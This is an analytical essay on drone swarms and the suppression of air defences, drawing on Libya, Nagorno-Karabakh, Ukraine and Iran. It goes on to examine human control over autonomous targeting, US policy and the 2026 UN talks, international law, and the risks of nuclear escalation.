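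The terrain also favoured Israel. The drones crossed flat, mostly empty desert, where a pilot could check a map for roads to see whether a slow-moving object might be a car. Over Europe's towns and motorways, the same pilots would have to identify many more such objects. The success of April 2024 shows that a prepared coalition can defeat one attack, but not that it could do so every week, as Ukraine has to.

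### How much the weapons coordinated

There is no clear evidence that the drones in any of these attacks swarmed in the sense of adjusting to one another in flight. CSIS uses "swarming" to describe Russia's overlapping flight paths and staggered timing, which planners can arrange before launch. Planners can also arrange in advance for drones to exhaust a sector before heavier weapons follow, as Ukraine does.

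The evidence that the weapons did not coordinate in flight is clearest for Iran's attack of April 2024. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Iranian crews program a route into the drone's navigation system before launch, and the versions that rely on inertial navigation emit no signals for a defender to detect. A drone that transmits nothing cannot bid for a task or report a target. Iran's October 2024 attack used only ballistic missiles, which cannot divide tasks among themselves in this way.

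At Abqaiq, the weapons hit several parts of the plant very accurately, but engineers can achieve that by giving each weapon its own coordinates. There is also no well-documented case of drones reassigning targets among themselves in Iran's later attacks, in 2025 and 2026.

Coordination between drones could easily go unnoticed in counts of launches and hits. If eight drones in a wave of 700 exchanged targets after losing two of their group, the national totals would look the same. Wreckage would be better evidence, because a drone needs a radio or a camera, and the right software, to respond to others nearby.

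## Campaigns that set out to destroy air defences

Most mass attacks in recent wars targeted what the air defences protected rather than the defences themselves. Advocates of swarms say they can disable a long-range defence for long enough that aircraft or troops can use the area it covered, which is a harder task. Since 2019, attackers have tried this in Libya, Syria, Nagorno-Karabakh, Ukraine and Iran. Drones helped each time, but the attackers who succeeded also had jammers, good intelligence or modern aircraft.

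### A gap for minutes or for weeks

A salvo gets through if the defence fails for a few minutes, but aircraft that fly over an area every day need the defence to stay out of action. Whether it does depends on how fast the defender repairs and replaces its equipment. Suppose that each day an attacker disables 30 per cent of the working batteries and repair crews return 10 per cent of the disabled ones to service. The share working settles at 25 per cent, where losses and repairs balance. If the attacks then stop, 64 per cent of the batteries are working a week later.

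An attacker with enough drones for one very large salvo can therefore open a gap in the defences, but the gap begins to close the next day. It lasts longer if the batteries are damaged beyond repair or their crews are afraid to switch on their radars.

### Libya and Syria

In 2019 the Libyan National Army was trying to take Tripoli, Libya's capital, from the rival Government of National Accord. Both sides used armed drones flown by foreign crews. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), by the political scientist Antonio Calcara and four co-authors, describes what happened to the drones.

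The United Arab Emirates had supplied the attackers with Pantsirs, a Russian short-range air defence system. Within a few months these had nearly wiped out the government's Bayraktar TB2s, Turkish drones that fire small guided missiles and return to base. In November 2019 Turkey sent the government missile batteries, trained crews and a powerful radar jammer. The jammer jammed the Pantsirs' radars, and the TB2s resumed their attacks. According to unconfirmed reports, Turkish drones destroyed at least twenty Pantsirs. In May 2020 the surviving crews switched off their radars and searched with cameras instead. They shot down several drones, but it was too late to save the siege.

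The TB2's results changed twice while the drone itself stayed much the same, so the jamming probably mattered more than the drone. The evidence can't fully isolate the jammer's effect, because Turkey sent other help at the same time.

Turkey used a similar combination in early 2020 against Syrian government forces in Idlib. It had only about twenty drones there, but also jammers, artillery and the means to locate Syrian soldiers through their phones. Its advantage dropped abruptly when the Syrians stopped using phones and passed messages on paper. Hecht (2022), in *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War*, writes that the Syrian forces recovered within 24 to 48 hours, stopped the ground attack that the drones were supporting, and retook lost territory.

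### Azerbaijan's opening attack

Azerbaijan kept its gap open for much longer. On 27 September 2020 it attacked to retake Nagorno-Karabakh, a mountainous region that most countries recognise as Azerbaijani but that Armenian forces had held since the 1990s. The war lasted 44 days. It ended on 10 November with a truce brokered by Moscow and large Armenian territorial concessions, according to CSIS's *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh*.

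Azerbaijan attacked Armenia's air defences first. It had converted Antonov An-2s, Soviet biplanes often used as crop dusters, to fly by remote control, and about sixty stood at one airfield a month before the war. It flew some of them towards the Armenian positions as bait. When Armenian radars tracked the biplanes, the radar signals revealed where the radars were, and Azerbaijan attacked the radars with anti-radiation missiles and loitering munitions.

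One of the loitering munitions was the Israeli-made Harop, which can find a radar by its emissions without further guidance. EVN Report, an Armenian magazine, says Harops significantly damaged the country's air defences. Turkish electronic warfare equipment blinded radars that were still working, and artillery fired on the defended positions. The TB2s could then search for targets at little risk.

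TRADOC had called this sequence stimulate-see-strike two years earlier, and Azerbaijan carried it out with old biplanes. It required several kinds of aircraft but not a swarm, and Hecht found that Azerbaijan used no swarms during the war.

### "Half in the first 15 minutes"

Bolen, whose swarm maneuver group draws on this war, writes that Azerbaijan destroyed half of Armenia's air defences and 40 per cent of its artillery in the first 15 minutes. He cites a 2022 book by John Antal, a retired US Army officer. If the figures were right, they would be the best evidence that drones can defeat air defences almost immediately.

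Azerbaijan's own announcements make its count of destroyed air-defence systems hard to believe. Hecht checked them day by day and found that the claimed total rose gradually to 61 on 7 October. Two days later the defence ministry cut it to 27 without explanation. The total then rose slowly again until President Aliyev gave a final figure of 73 after the war.

If Armenia lost 73 systems, it must have had at least that many. To destroy half of them in 15 minutes, Azerbaijan would have had to destroy about 37, or one every 24 seconds. Yet on the thirteenth day of the war it claimed to have destroyed only 27. Both claims could be true if Armenia started with far fewer systems and brought in the rest later, but nearly all the destruction of those thirteen days would still have had to happen in the first 15 minutes. Hecht does not discuss the 15-minute claim, but he notes that the strike videos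 show far fewer air-defence targets than the ministry announced.

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* puts losses in the first phase of the war at around sixty, close to the total Azerbaijan announced and then withdrew. Hecht's caution seems more justified, since governments rarely lower their own claims without a reason.

There is good evidence that the defences failed within days, which is quick by any ordinary standard. *War Update For November 19, 2020* (Sanamyan, 2020) reports that on 30 September, the fourth day of the war, Armenia's chief of the general staff told the prime minister that the war had to stop within days because of the losses from air attack. Azerbaijan's drones concentrated on air defences in the first days and attacked them less often afterwards, which suggests that its commanders were satisfied with the result.

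### An old and thin defence

The Armenian air defence, which some accounts call formidable, had little in common with the layered Russian network that the swarm proposals are meant to defeat. Most of its missile systems were designed in the 1960s and 1970s. Some could not detect aircraft as small and slow as the drones, and others could detect them but not reach their altitude. The systems shared little data, so a crew that had found a drone often could not pass the track to a crew able to shoot at it. Commanders also placed the systems too far forward, in exposed positions, and sometimes deployed them alone.

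Hecht considers Armenia's modern Tors its only real threat to the TB2s, but there were apparently just six of them for a whole mountainous region.

Movses Hakobyan, who led Armenia's general staff until 2018, said after the war that the country had bought the older Osa system instead of more Tors, and that the Osas did not hit a single drone in 44 days, according to Caucasus Watch's *Political Crisis in Armenia*. Sanamyan reports that Hakobyan also complained about government spending on Su-30 fighter jets, which were not used in the war because they had no weapons. Hakobyan had quarrelled with the prime minister and had his own record to protect, but his account of the Osas matches that of outside analysts.

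Success in an earlier clash may have made the Armenians complacent. After four days of fighting in July 2020, an Armenian general said the army had destroyed more than a dozen Israeli-made drones. Azerbaijan then added the TB2, which could fire from up to 8 kilometres away and find targets for the other drones.

Armenia claimed to have shot down 264 drones by the end of the war. Independent researchers documented 26 losses. The true number may be higher, because photographs rarely show every crash, but a tenfold difference is hard to explain that way.

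The defence improved in the later weeks, when newer missile systems and Russian jammers came into use. But by Hecht's account the strikes on air defences went on throughout the war, and near the end a drone watched a Tor from a safe distance until its crew parked it in a garage, where loitering munitions destroyed it. *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) therefore goes too far in saying that the newer systems ended the drone campaign, though it adds that this came too late to have a real effect.

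Karabakh's air defence was still below full strength three years after the truce, according to RCDS's *Pashinyan’s Assertions and The Realities of Nagorno-Karabakh’s Final Battle*, an Armenian analysis of the fighting in 2023. Azerbaijan watched the territory round the clock, and Russian peacekeepers passed on its warnings that it would strike any air-defence equipment the Armenians deployed. Azerbaijan thereby kept the defences weak for three years while using very few munitions. When it attacked again, the Armenians lost one Tor in its hangar in the opening minutes.

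### What the drones added

Azerbaijan could not have done this with its crewed aircraft. Its only fighters were 13 unmodernised Soviet-era MiG-29s, according to IRSEM, the French defence ministry's research institute. The drones let it search defended ground for hours without risking pilots. They also helped make the sky safe enough for crewed aircraft, mostly Su-25 attack jets and helicopters, which flew about 600 sorties during the war.

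Hecht argues that an air force like Israel's or America's would have done as well, and perhaps better, because its aircraft carry bigger bombs. That seems right, but few countries can afford such an air force. The Moscow Times (2020) made the same point a month after the truce: drones give small and middle powers much of what an air force offers for far less money, and they are spreading faster than the defences against them. Azerbaijan used drones in place of aircraft it could not buy. The United States would gain less from them because it already has the aircraft.

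Photographs and videos confirm that the drones destroyed 563 vehicles, guns and other items once the defences had failed, about 13 a day. Artillery made up 38 per cent of these and trucks 28 per cent, so most of the strikes fell on supporting forces behind the front line.

Azerbaijan still suffered heavy losses on the ground. It admitted to at least 2,900 dead, and its first ground attacks failed even while the drones were destroying the air defences. The decisive fight, for the hilltop city of Shusha, took place in fog that kept the drones away. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces troops reached the city after a five-day march and, supported by artillery, fought Armenian tanks with rocket-propelled grenades and portable missiles.

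### Ukrainian attacks on Russian batteries

Russia's air defences are a far harder test than Armenia's, and Ukraine has attacked them since the first days of the 2022 invasion. Ukrainian TB2s destroyed several Russian air-defence vehicles in the opening weeks, when the Russian columns were moving and badly coordinated. Russia soon shot down eight or nine of the roughly twenty TB2s Ukraine was thought to have, according to Calcara and colleagues. By June a Ukrainian pilot was calling the TB2s "almost useless" against the defences Russia had built up. They had been effective for only a few weeks, because Russian crews then set up and connected their equipment.

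Ukraine turned to combinations of weapons. On 14 September 2023 it attacked a long-range S-400 battery near Yevpatoria in occupied Crimea. Ukrainian security officials told reporters that drones struck the battery's radars first and Neptune cruise missiles then hit the launchers. If their account is accurate, cheap drones blinded the battery so that heavier weapons could destroy it, which is very close to what advocates of massed drones propose.

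The attack did not obviously open the way for later strikes. Eight days afterwards, cruise missiles hit the headquarters of Russia's Black Sea Fleet in Sevastopol. But cruise missiles had also hit a submarine and a landing ship in the same port on 13 September, the day before the attack, so they could evidently get through while the battery was still working.

In 2024 Ukraine also fired American ATACMS ballistic missiles at batteries in Crimea. The missiles arrive within minutes, so a battery has much less chance of moving away than it has during the long flight of a propeller-driven drone.

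Photographs confirm that Russia has lost hundreds of air-defence vehicles and radars since 2022, but the network as a whole has recovered and improved, as the falling hit rate of Ukraine's guided rockets suggests. Ukraine has opened gaps for particular missile strikes, but none that would let its aircraft operate freely for weeks.

Russia's size helps to explain this. Russia makes its own interceptors and can move batteries from one region to another, while Armenia depended on what it had bought. Ukraine also lacks the large force of stealth aircraft that Israel and the United States used against Iran.

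### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Israel began dismantling Iran's air defences well before the June 2025 war. On 26 October 2024 its aircraft struck several sites, and American and Israeli officials later said that Iran's Russian-made S-300 batteries, the best it had, were out of action.

The main campaign began on 13 June 2025. About 200 Israeli aircraft attacked, while agents inside Iran launched their smuggled drones at air-defence sites and missile launchers. By 16 June Israel claimed control of the sky over Tehran. Its aircraft kept returning until the ceasefire on 24 June, and Israel says it lost some drones but no crewed aircraft. The counts of destroyed batteries also come from Israel, but its pilots could hardly have flown over the capital for more than a week if the air defences had still worked.

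On 22 June American bombers struck Iran's nuclear sites. General Dan Caine, America's most senior military officer, said he knew of no shots fired at them on the way in, and that Iran's missile crews did not seem to have seen them. Israel's campaign helped, but the bombers were stealthy and other aircraft flew as decoys, so the raid might have succeeded without it.

Unlike aircraft, the smuggled drones could take off close to their targets, as Ukraine's did in Operation Spiderweb, and they gave the air-defence crews almost no warning. That was especially valuable in the first hour, before Israeli aircraft had established control. Intelligence officers had spent years locating the sites, and stealth aircraft and long-range missiles struck in the same hours, so the drones can't be credited with the whole result. Outsiders can't tell how many batteries the drones disabled, or whether the campaign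 would have failed without them.

In July 2025 an Iranian general said that the army had replaced its damaged air defences with systems from storage. If so, Iran had equipment back in place within weeks. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, eight months after the ceasefire, and any defences Iran had restored did not stop them from once more gaining enough control of the air to hunt mobile launchers across the country.

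The 2026 campaign is weak evidence for swarms, because two of the world's most capable air forces were attacking a defence that one of them had already beaten. It is better evidence of how long an air defence takes to rebuild. Replacing launchers and radars can take only weeks, but a working network also needs trained crews, tested links and batteries in places the enemy doesn't know. Eight months may be too short for that, especially after the opponent has spent twelve days learning how the network behaves.

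### Whether the drone always gets through

Bolen claims that drones used in large numbers "will always get through". Three years earlier, Calcara and colleagues had examined the same idea and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Hecht had also rejected it as a lesson from Karabakh, because no one can assume that the next opponent will be as weak as Armenia.

Calcara and colleagues ask whether drones make it easier to enter defended airspace, either by avoiding detection or by saturating the defence. They distinguish making an attack easier from making it easy. If a new technology cuts the distance at which radars detect an aircraft from 300 kilometres to 200, the attacker gains something, but the defenders still have time to respond. A cut from 130 kilometres to 30 may leave them no time.

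They then examined three reasons people think drones are hard to stop: their small size, low altitude and slow speed. A TB2 drone has a wingspan of 12 metres, wider than an F-16 fighter's, and an object's shape and its angle to the radar affect the reflection more than its size does. Flying low delays detection by ground radars, but other aircraft have done that since the Second World War, and it brings the drone within range of guns. Radars often filter out slow objects to avoid tracking birds and cars, but engineers can change the filters, and modern computers can follow hundreds of objects at once.

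They were much less definite about saturation. They noted that jammers and microwave weapons don't use up interceptors, that guns carry hundreds of rounds, and that better computing helps the defender as well as the attacker. They also expected cheap drones to have to trade range against payload, so hardening might be enough to protect the most important sites. But they wrote that "mass might very well yield an offensive advantage", and their main complaint was that other analysts had looked at only one side of the contest.

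The evidence cited on saturation was thin. It came from Syria, where Russian forces disabled more than 150 drones between 2018 and 2020 and repelled around sixty combined drone and missile attacks on one air base in 2019 alone. That is a good record, but Russia has since launched 728 drones at Ukraine in a single night.

The study also covered only armed drones weighing more than 600 kilograms at take-off. That excludes the Shahed, which weighs about 200 kilograms and has been used in most of the saturation attacks since 2022. Calcara and colleagues left smaller drones out because they thought that short range and light payloads limited them to minor tactical effects. Ukraine's one-way drones have since proved that wrong by disrupting a large share of Russia's oil refining. The study also left out decoys, jamming drones and anti-radiation weapons, although decoys, jamming and radar-homing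 munitions did much to defeat the air defences over Karabakh.

Within its limits, the study has held up well. Ukraine's experience with the TB2 supports its main claim that large, reusable drones could not regularly enter airspace covered by a modern, connected defence.

A one-way drone, by contrast, has to survive only once. Suppose a defence shoots down half of all the drones that enter its area on each flight. A reusable drone lasts two flights on average, which is ruinous if it costs several million dollars. If the attacker sends a hundred cheap one-way drones instead, fifty arrive. The same defence can therefore defeat reusable drones such as the TB2, as Calcara and colleagues argue, and still let through part of a large swarm, as Bolen argues.

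Getting some drones through is not enough for Bolen's formation, which is supposed to break up the defences so that crewed forces can enter. The drones have to find the batteries, hit important parts, and do it again as replacements appear. Most of the one-way drones that have got through in Ukraine and Russia flew to fixed targets such as refineries and power stations, but most modern batteries move.

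## Human control, law and escalation

Drones sent after mobile batteries may reach the area hours after launch, out of contact with their operators. Commanders must therefore decide beforehand how much the drones may do alone. Commanders can approve each attack, supervise a group and stop attacks that look wrong, or authorise software to select targets within a set area and time. Swarm proposals tend to favour the third option, which is fast and needs no radio link but raises the hardest legal questions. Some proposals would also let software decide when to launch.

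### Why planners move away from approving each attack

With individual approval, often called "human in the loop", the drone sends an operator an image of a possible target and waits for approval before attacking. A supervised drone attacks unless the operator intervenes. In an authorised zone, a commander sets the boundaries, the period and the permitted kinds of target, and software selects each target.

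Approving each attack individually requires more operators as the number of drones grows. If an operator needs 20 seconds to check a target and forty drones find targets in the same minute, one person can approve only three attacks in that minute, and approving all forty takes fourteen people. A lone supervisor with a veto would also have time to check only three, and would have to let the other 37 attacks proceed unchecked or stop them all.

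Time pressure weakens human control even when a person decides whether to fire. In 2003 an American Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both airmen, after the system's software classified the aircraft as a missile. The crew had very little time to decide and little information beyond the software's classification.

An army could hire fourteen operators, but they could not direct the drones once the links failed. A jammed drone can break off, attack a target that an operator chose earlier, or choose one itself. If it always breaks off, the defender can stop the attack by jamming alone. Choosing the target earlier does not help against a radar that has since moved. Jamming and mobile targets together therefore make the strongest case for letting drones choose their own targets within authorised zones.

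There are intermediate options. An operator could pick one battery and let the drone search for it near its last known position, or a commander could limit attacks within a zone to objects that transmit like a particular military radar.

### Reconnaissance strike zones

Bolen's version of an authorised area is the reconnaissance strike zone, a three-dimensional block of space in which the drones of his swarm maneuver group could select and attack targets without further approval. If a zone held only friendly drones, other forces could also fire into it without asking for clearance. He expects this to cut the time between finding a target and striking it to seconds.

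The military case for autonomous attacks on air-defence radars is good, because the radars may transmit only briefly and a large military radar resembles few civilian objects. Raids are harder to justify, because Bolen's target list for them includes power plants and telecommunications, which civilians also use.

Bolen writes that Azerbaijan used such zones in 2020. But he also writes that satellites, reconnaissance drones and small hidden teams identified the targets, and that people flew the TB2s remotely. The radar-homing Harop is closer to what he proposes. The war is therefore better evidence for removing delays in clearing fire than for letting software choose targets.

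His rule for jammed drones is riskier. They would follow their algorithms or "conduct a terminal attack", but he does not specify what a drone should hit if it has not yet found a target. An opponent who knew the rule could provoke attacks by switching on a jammer among decoys or near a town.

How often the drones hit civilians would depend on how many civilians were in the zone as well as on the software. Suppose a zone contains 20 air-defence vehicles and 5,000 civilian ones, and the software recognises 95 per cent of the military vehicles and mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a military one. It would select 19 military vehicles and five civilian ones, so about a fifth of the attacks would be mistakes. If people fleeing the fighting brought in another 5,000 vehicles, the same software would select ten civilian vehicles, and about a third of the attacks would be mistakes.

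A zone that was nearly empty when the commander approved it can therefore become dangerous within hours. Bolen acknowledges that better identification is needed to reduce unintended harm, especially over populated areas or near friendly troops. But he defines the zones by area, with no time limit, and his raiding groups would stay in enemy territory for as long as their supplies allowed.

### Launching when an enemy strike is detected

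Drones stored near the enemy could be destroyed before anyone orders them to take off. Bolen would therefore let these drones "scramble" without human approval if sensors detected the start of an enemy first strike.

Scrambling normally means taking off quickly, and it need not lead to an attack. Air forces have long planned to send bombers up on warning because their crews can turn back. But Bolen also wants the groups programmed to carry out existing war plans either on human approval or when "engagement criteria" are met. Read literally, this would let software launch the counterattack as well as the aircraft.

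Even a good warning system would produce mostly false alarms, because real first strikes are so rare. Suppose that during a crisis the chance of a real strike on any day is 1 in 1,000, and that the system detects 99 per cent of real strikes but raises a false alarm on one in 200 days without a strike. Over 100,000 crisis days it would give 99 correct alarms and about 500 false ones, so about five alarms in six would be false. In a single 60-day crisis, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 26 per cent.

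If a second, independent system of the same quality also had to raise the alarm, about 98 correct alarms and two or three false ones would remain. This is a large improvement, but a shared software fault or a deliberate deception could trigger both systems at once.

People can also use knowledge that sensors don't provide. In September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov might have judged wrongly, but an automatic launch rule would have given him no chance to assess the warning.

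If the drones only took off, their operator might lose little more than fuel and some aircraft in a false alarm. But the opponent would see up to 1,012 aircraft per regiment taking off near its border and would not know they had orders to wait.

### US policy

The United States does not ban autonomous weapons. It first issued its main rules on them in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires the weapons to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not necessarily require a person to approve each attack.

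The directive separates weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets an operator has selected, though it may find and track them by itself. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous one that a person can stop before it does unacceptable damage.

Selecting a target means choosing a particular one, such as a specific formation of tanks, rather than naming a type, such as every tank of a certain model. A drone ordered to attack any S-400 radar in a zone would therefore be autonomous, even though a commander had chosen both the zone and the type of radar.

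Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defence can waive these reviews for urgent military need. Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against saturation attacks are exempt if they fire only at equipment. A supervised automatic gun that defends a base against a swarm can therefore skip reviews that an autonomous swarm would usually need.

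A substantial change to the software, targets or expected countermeasures requires a new review. That could be awkward in a war like Ukraine's, where opponents can learn to jam a new drone control system within weeks. However, routine updates might not count as substantial.

The Department of Defense also requires a weapon to finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else to stop or get further input from an operator. A jammed drone cannot contact an operator, so Bolen's terminal attack could comply only if the drone still had a valid target and was within those limits.

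The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update these rules within 90 days and review them every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December. The order requires the Pentagon to respect the chain of command and keeps commanders accountable, but does not specify when a person must approve an attack.

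Analysts disagree about how much the definitions of autonomous weapons need to change. CSIS wants to treat the whole chain from detection to strike as a single weapon system. This would suit a swarm in which one drone's software finds a radar and another drone attacks it, because the attacking drone only follows an instruction but no person selected the target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing categories, which people routinely confuse.

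Congress may add its own rules. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, though committee approval alone does not make them law.

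The Pentagon is preparing to use such weapons on a larger scale. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in early October, and a memo two months later set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out its main duties for attackers. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the basic duties as customary law. These duties bind people and states, so a commander cannot pass them to a machine.

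Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An air-defence radar is plainly a military objective, but it can be hard to recognise. An airport radar also transmits and rotates, and software trained on few examples of airport radars might confuse the two.

Under the rule of proportionality, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. That advantage can change during a battle, since destroying the last working radar over a corridor may be worth far more than destroying one of ten. A drone without communications cannot receive updates on how many radars are left, so it may attack on the basis of a judgement that was reasonable at launch but no longer is.

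The principle of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify targets and to cancel an attack if the target turns out not to be military or the civilian harm would be excessive. A drone on a three-hour flight gives a commander time to learn that refugees have entered the zone, but the commander can respond only if the drone can still receive orders. One remedy is an authorisation that expires, so that a drone stops attacking if it receives no fresh signal for an hour. The defender could then defeat the drones by jamming them for an hour, so every such limit has a military disadvantage.

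The law does not clearly forbid all authorised zones. A short-lived zone over open sea, limited to warships, could be easier to defend legally than a human-approved strike on a crowded town. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has recommended limits of this kind since 2021. It would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, and would limit how long and how widely the weapons operate. It would also ban autonomous weapons designed to attack people.

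### The 2026 United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. A group of government experts had a mandate to draft elements of an agreement by consensus, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding (United Nations, 2025). The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

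The most important requirement for strike zones is that a person check the target before a strike. UNN's *США та росія послабили правила для бойового ШІ* (2026), from a Ukrainian news agency, reports that the United States and Russia weakened the draft rules for combat AI, which no longer required this check.

The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the 128 member states decide by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked the mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open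 to negotiating one.

Delegates instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Because drafting will run through 2028, new binding rules under this treaty are unlikely before 2029, and the countries best able to build large swarms can still block them after that.

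### How attacks on air defences could escalate

Even a lawful attack on air defences could start a wider war. The argument that it might lead to nuclear use has three premises of unequal strength.

The first premise is that air defences often protect nuclear forces as well as conventional ones. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and others call this overlap entanglement. Kaliningrad contains a radar that warns of nuclear attack and missiles that can carry nuclear warheads, while China's DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. An attacker who opens a corridor for conventional aircraft may therefore also expose nuclear weapons. This premise is well supported, but it applies more in some places than in others.

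The second premise is that the defender may take the attack for the start of a larger one. Blinding radars and cutting communications would be sensible first steps in an attempt to destroy a country's nuclear forces. Russia's published nuclear policy gives this concern some support. The 2020 version allowed nuclear use after an attack on critical sites whose loss would undermine Russia's ability to respond with nuclear weapons. A revision in November 2024 also allowed it if Russia received reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross its border. Such documents are also meant to frighten opponents, so they do not reliably predict what a government would do.

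Autonomous targeting could make a misunderstanding harder to correct. If software selects the targets and the communication links fail, the attacker may not know for hours what the drones have hit, so it cannot credibly assure the opponent that they did not hit the warning radars. Planners can exclude the areas around those radars from targeting, but this reassures the opponent only if it believes that the exclusion exists and works.

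The third premise is that vulnerable launchers give each side a reason to fire first. Suppose each side has ten launchers with ten drones each, and a surprise attack would destroy six of the other side's launchers. A government that waits faces 100 drones if its opponent attacks, while one that fires first faces 40 in reply. A government that cared only about minimising that number would fire first if it thought the chance of an enemy attack was above 40 per cent. If dispersal meant that a surprise attack could destroy only one launcher, the threshold would rise to 90 per cent. Both thresholds would be higher for a government that also wanted to avoid starting an avoidable war.

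Hidden, mobile launchers can therefore make a crisis safer. They also weaken the case for automatic launch, since drones that can survive a first strike can wait for an order. Bolen wants both dispersed, hardened storage and permission to launch on warning, but better protection in storage reduces the need for that permission. However, an opponent who cannot find the launchers may fear that they are about to fire.

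### The 2024 strikes on Russian warning radars

In May 2024, Ukrainian drones hit a ballistic-missile warning station at Armavir, in southern Russia, and satellite images showed damage to one of its two radars. Days later, another drone attacked a warning radar near Orsk, well over 1,000 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory, with little visible effect.

The American government was worried, and an official told The Washington Post that Russia could think its nuclear deterrent was under attack. The official also said the sites had not supported the war in Ukraine. A Ukrainian official replied that Russia used the radars to watch Ukrainian drones and missiles. The disagreement illustrates entanglement, because the same radar could be a conventional target to one government and a nuclear one to another.

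Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. It also did not use them when Ukraine destroyed nuclear-capable bombers in Operation Spiderweb the following year, or in November 2026, when it claimed to have shot down more than 1,400 drones in one night. These cases are strong evidence against the idea that any attack on nuclear-related equipment, or any mass drone attack, automatically leads to nuclear use.

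The 2024 attacks on Russian warning radars are much weaker evidence about a war between nuclear powers. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so damage to a warning radar could not prepare the way for a Ukrainian nuclear strike. The United States could follow such damage with a nuclear strike, and Moscow would have to consider that possibility within minutes. The 2024 attacks also left most of Russia's warning network working, whereas a large swarm might disable several sites at once.

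### The case that swarms make war less likely

Supporters reply that forward-based drones could prevent the war in which these dangers arise. If drones already in the region could strike back on the first day, an aggressor could not count on seizing territory before American reinforcements arrived. Bolen proposes demonstrating the drones' range and lethality in peacetime to make aggressors doubt they could succeed.

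Losing machines may also create less pressure to retaliate than losing crews. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment and said that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might well have decided differently if a pilot had died.

But leaders may take more risks with aircraft they are willing to lose. Bolen counts this as an advantage, since expendable drones allow "audacious, high-risk, high-reward operations". Opponents may also be more willing to shoot at drones. Uncrewed forces could therefore lead to more frequent but less dangerous clashes.

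The deterrence argument is strongest for drones that attack the invading force. Ships crossing the Taiwan Strait are clearly part of an invasion, and sinking them does not blind a nuclear warning system. Drones able to stop these ships could deter a seizure of the island without the much greater risk of misunderstanding that comes with attacking radars on the Chinese mainland.
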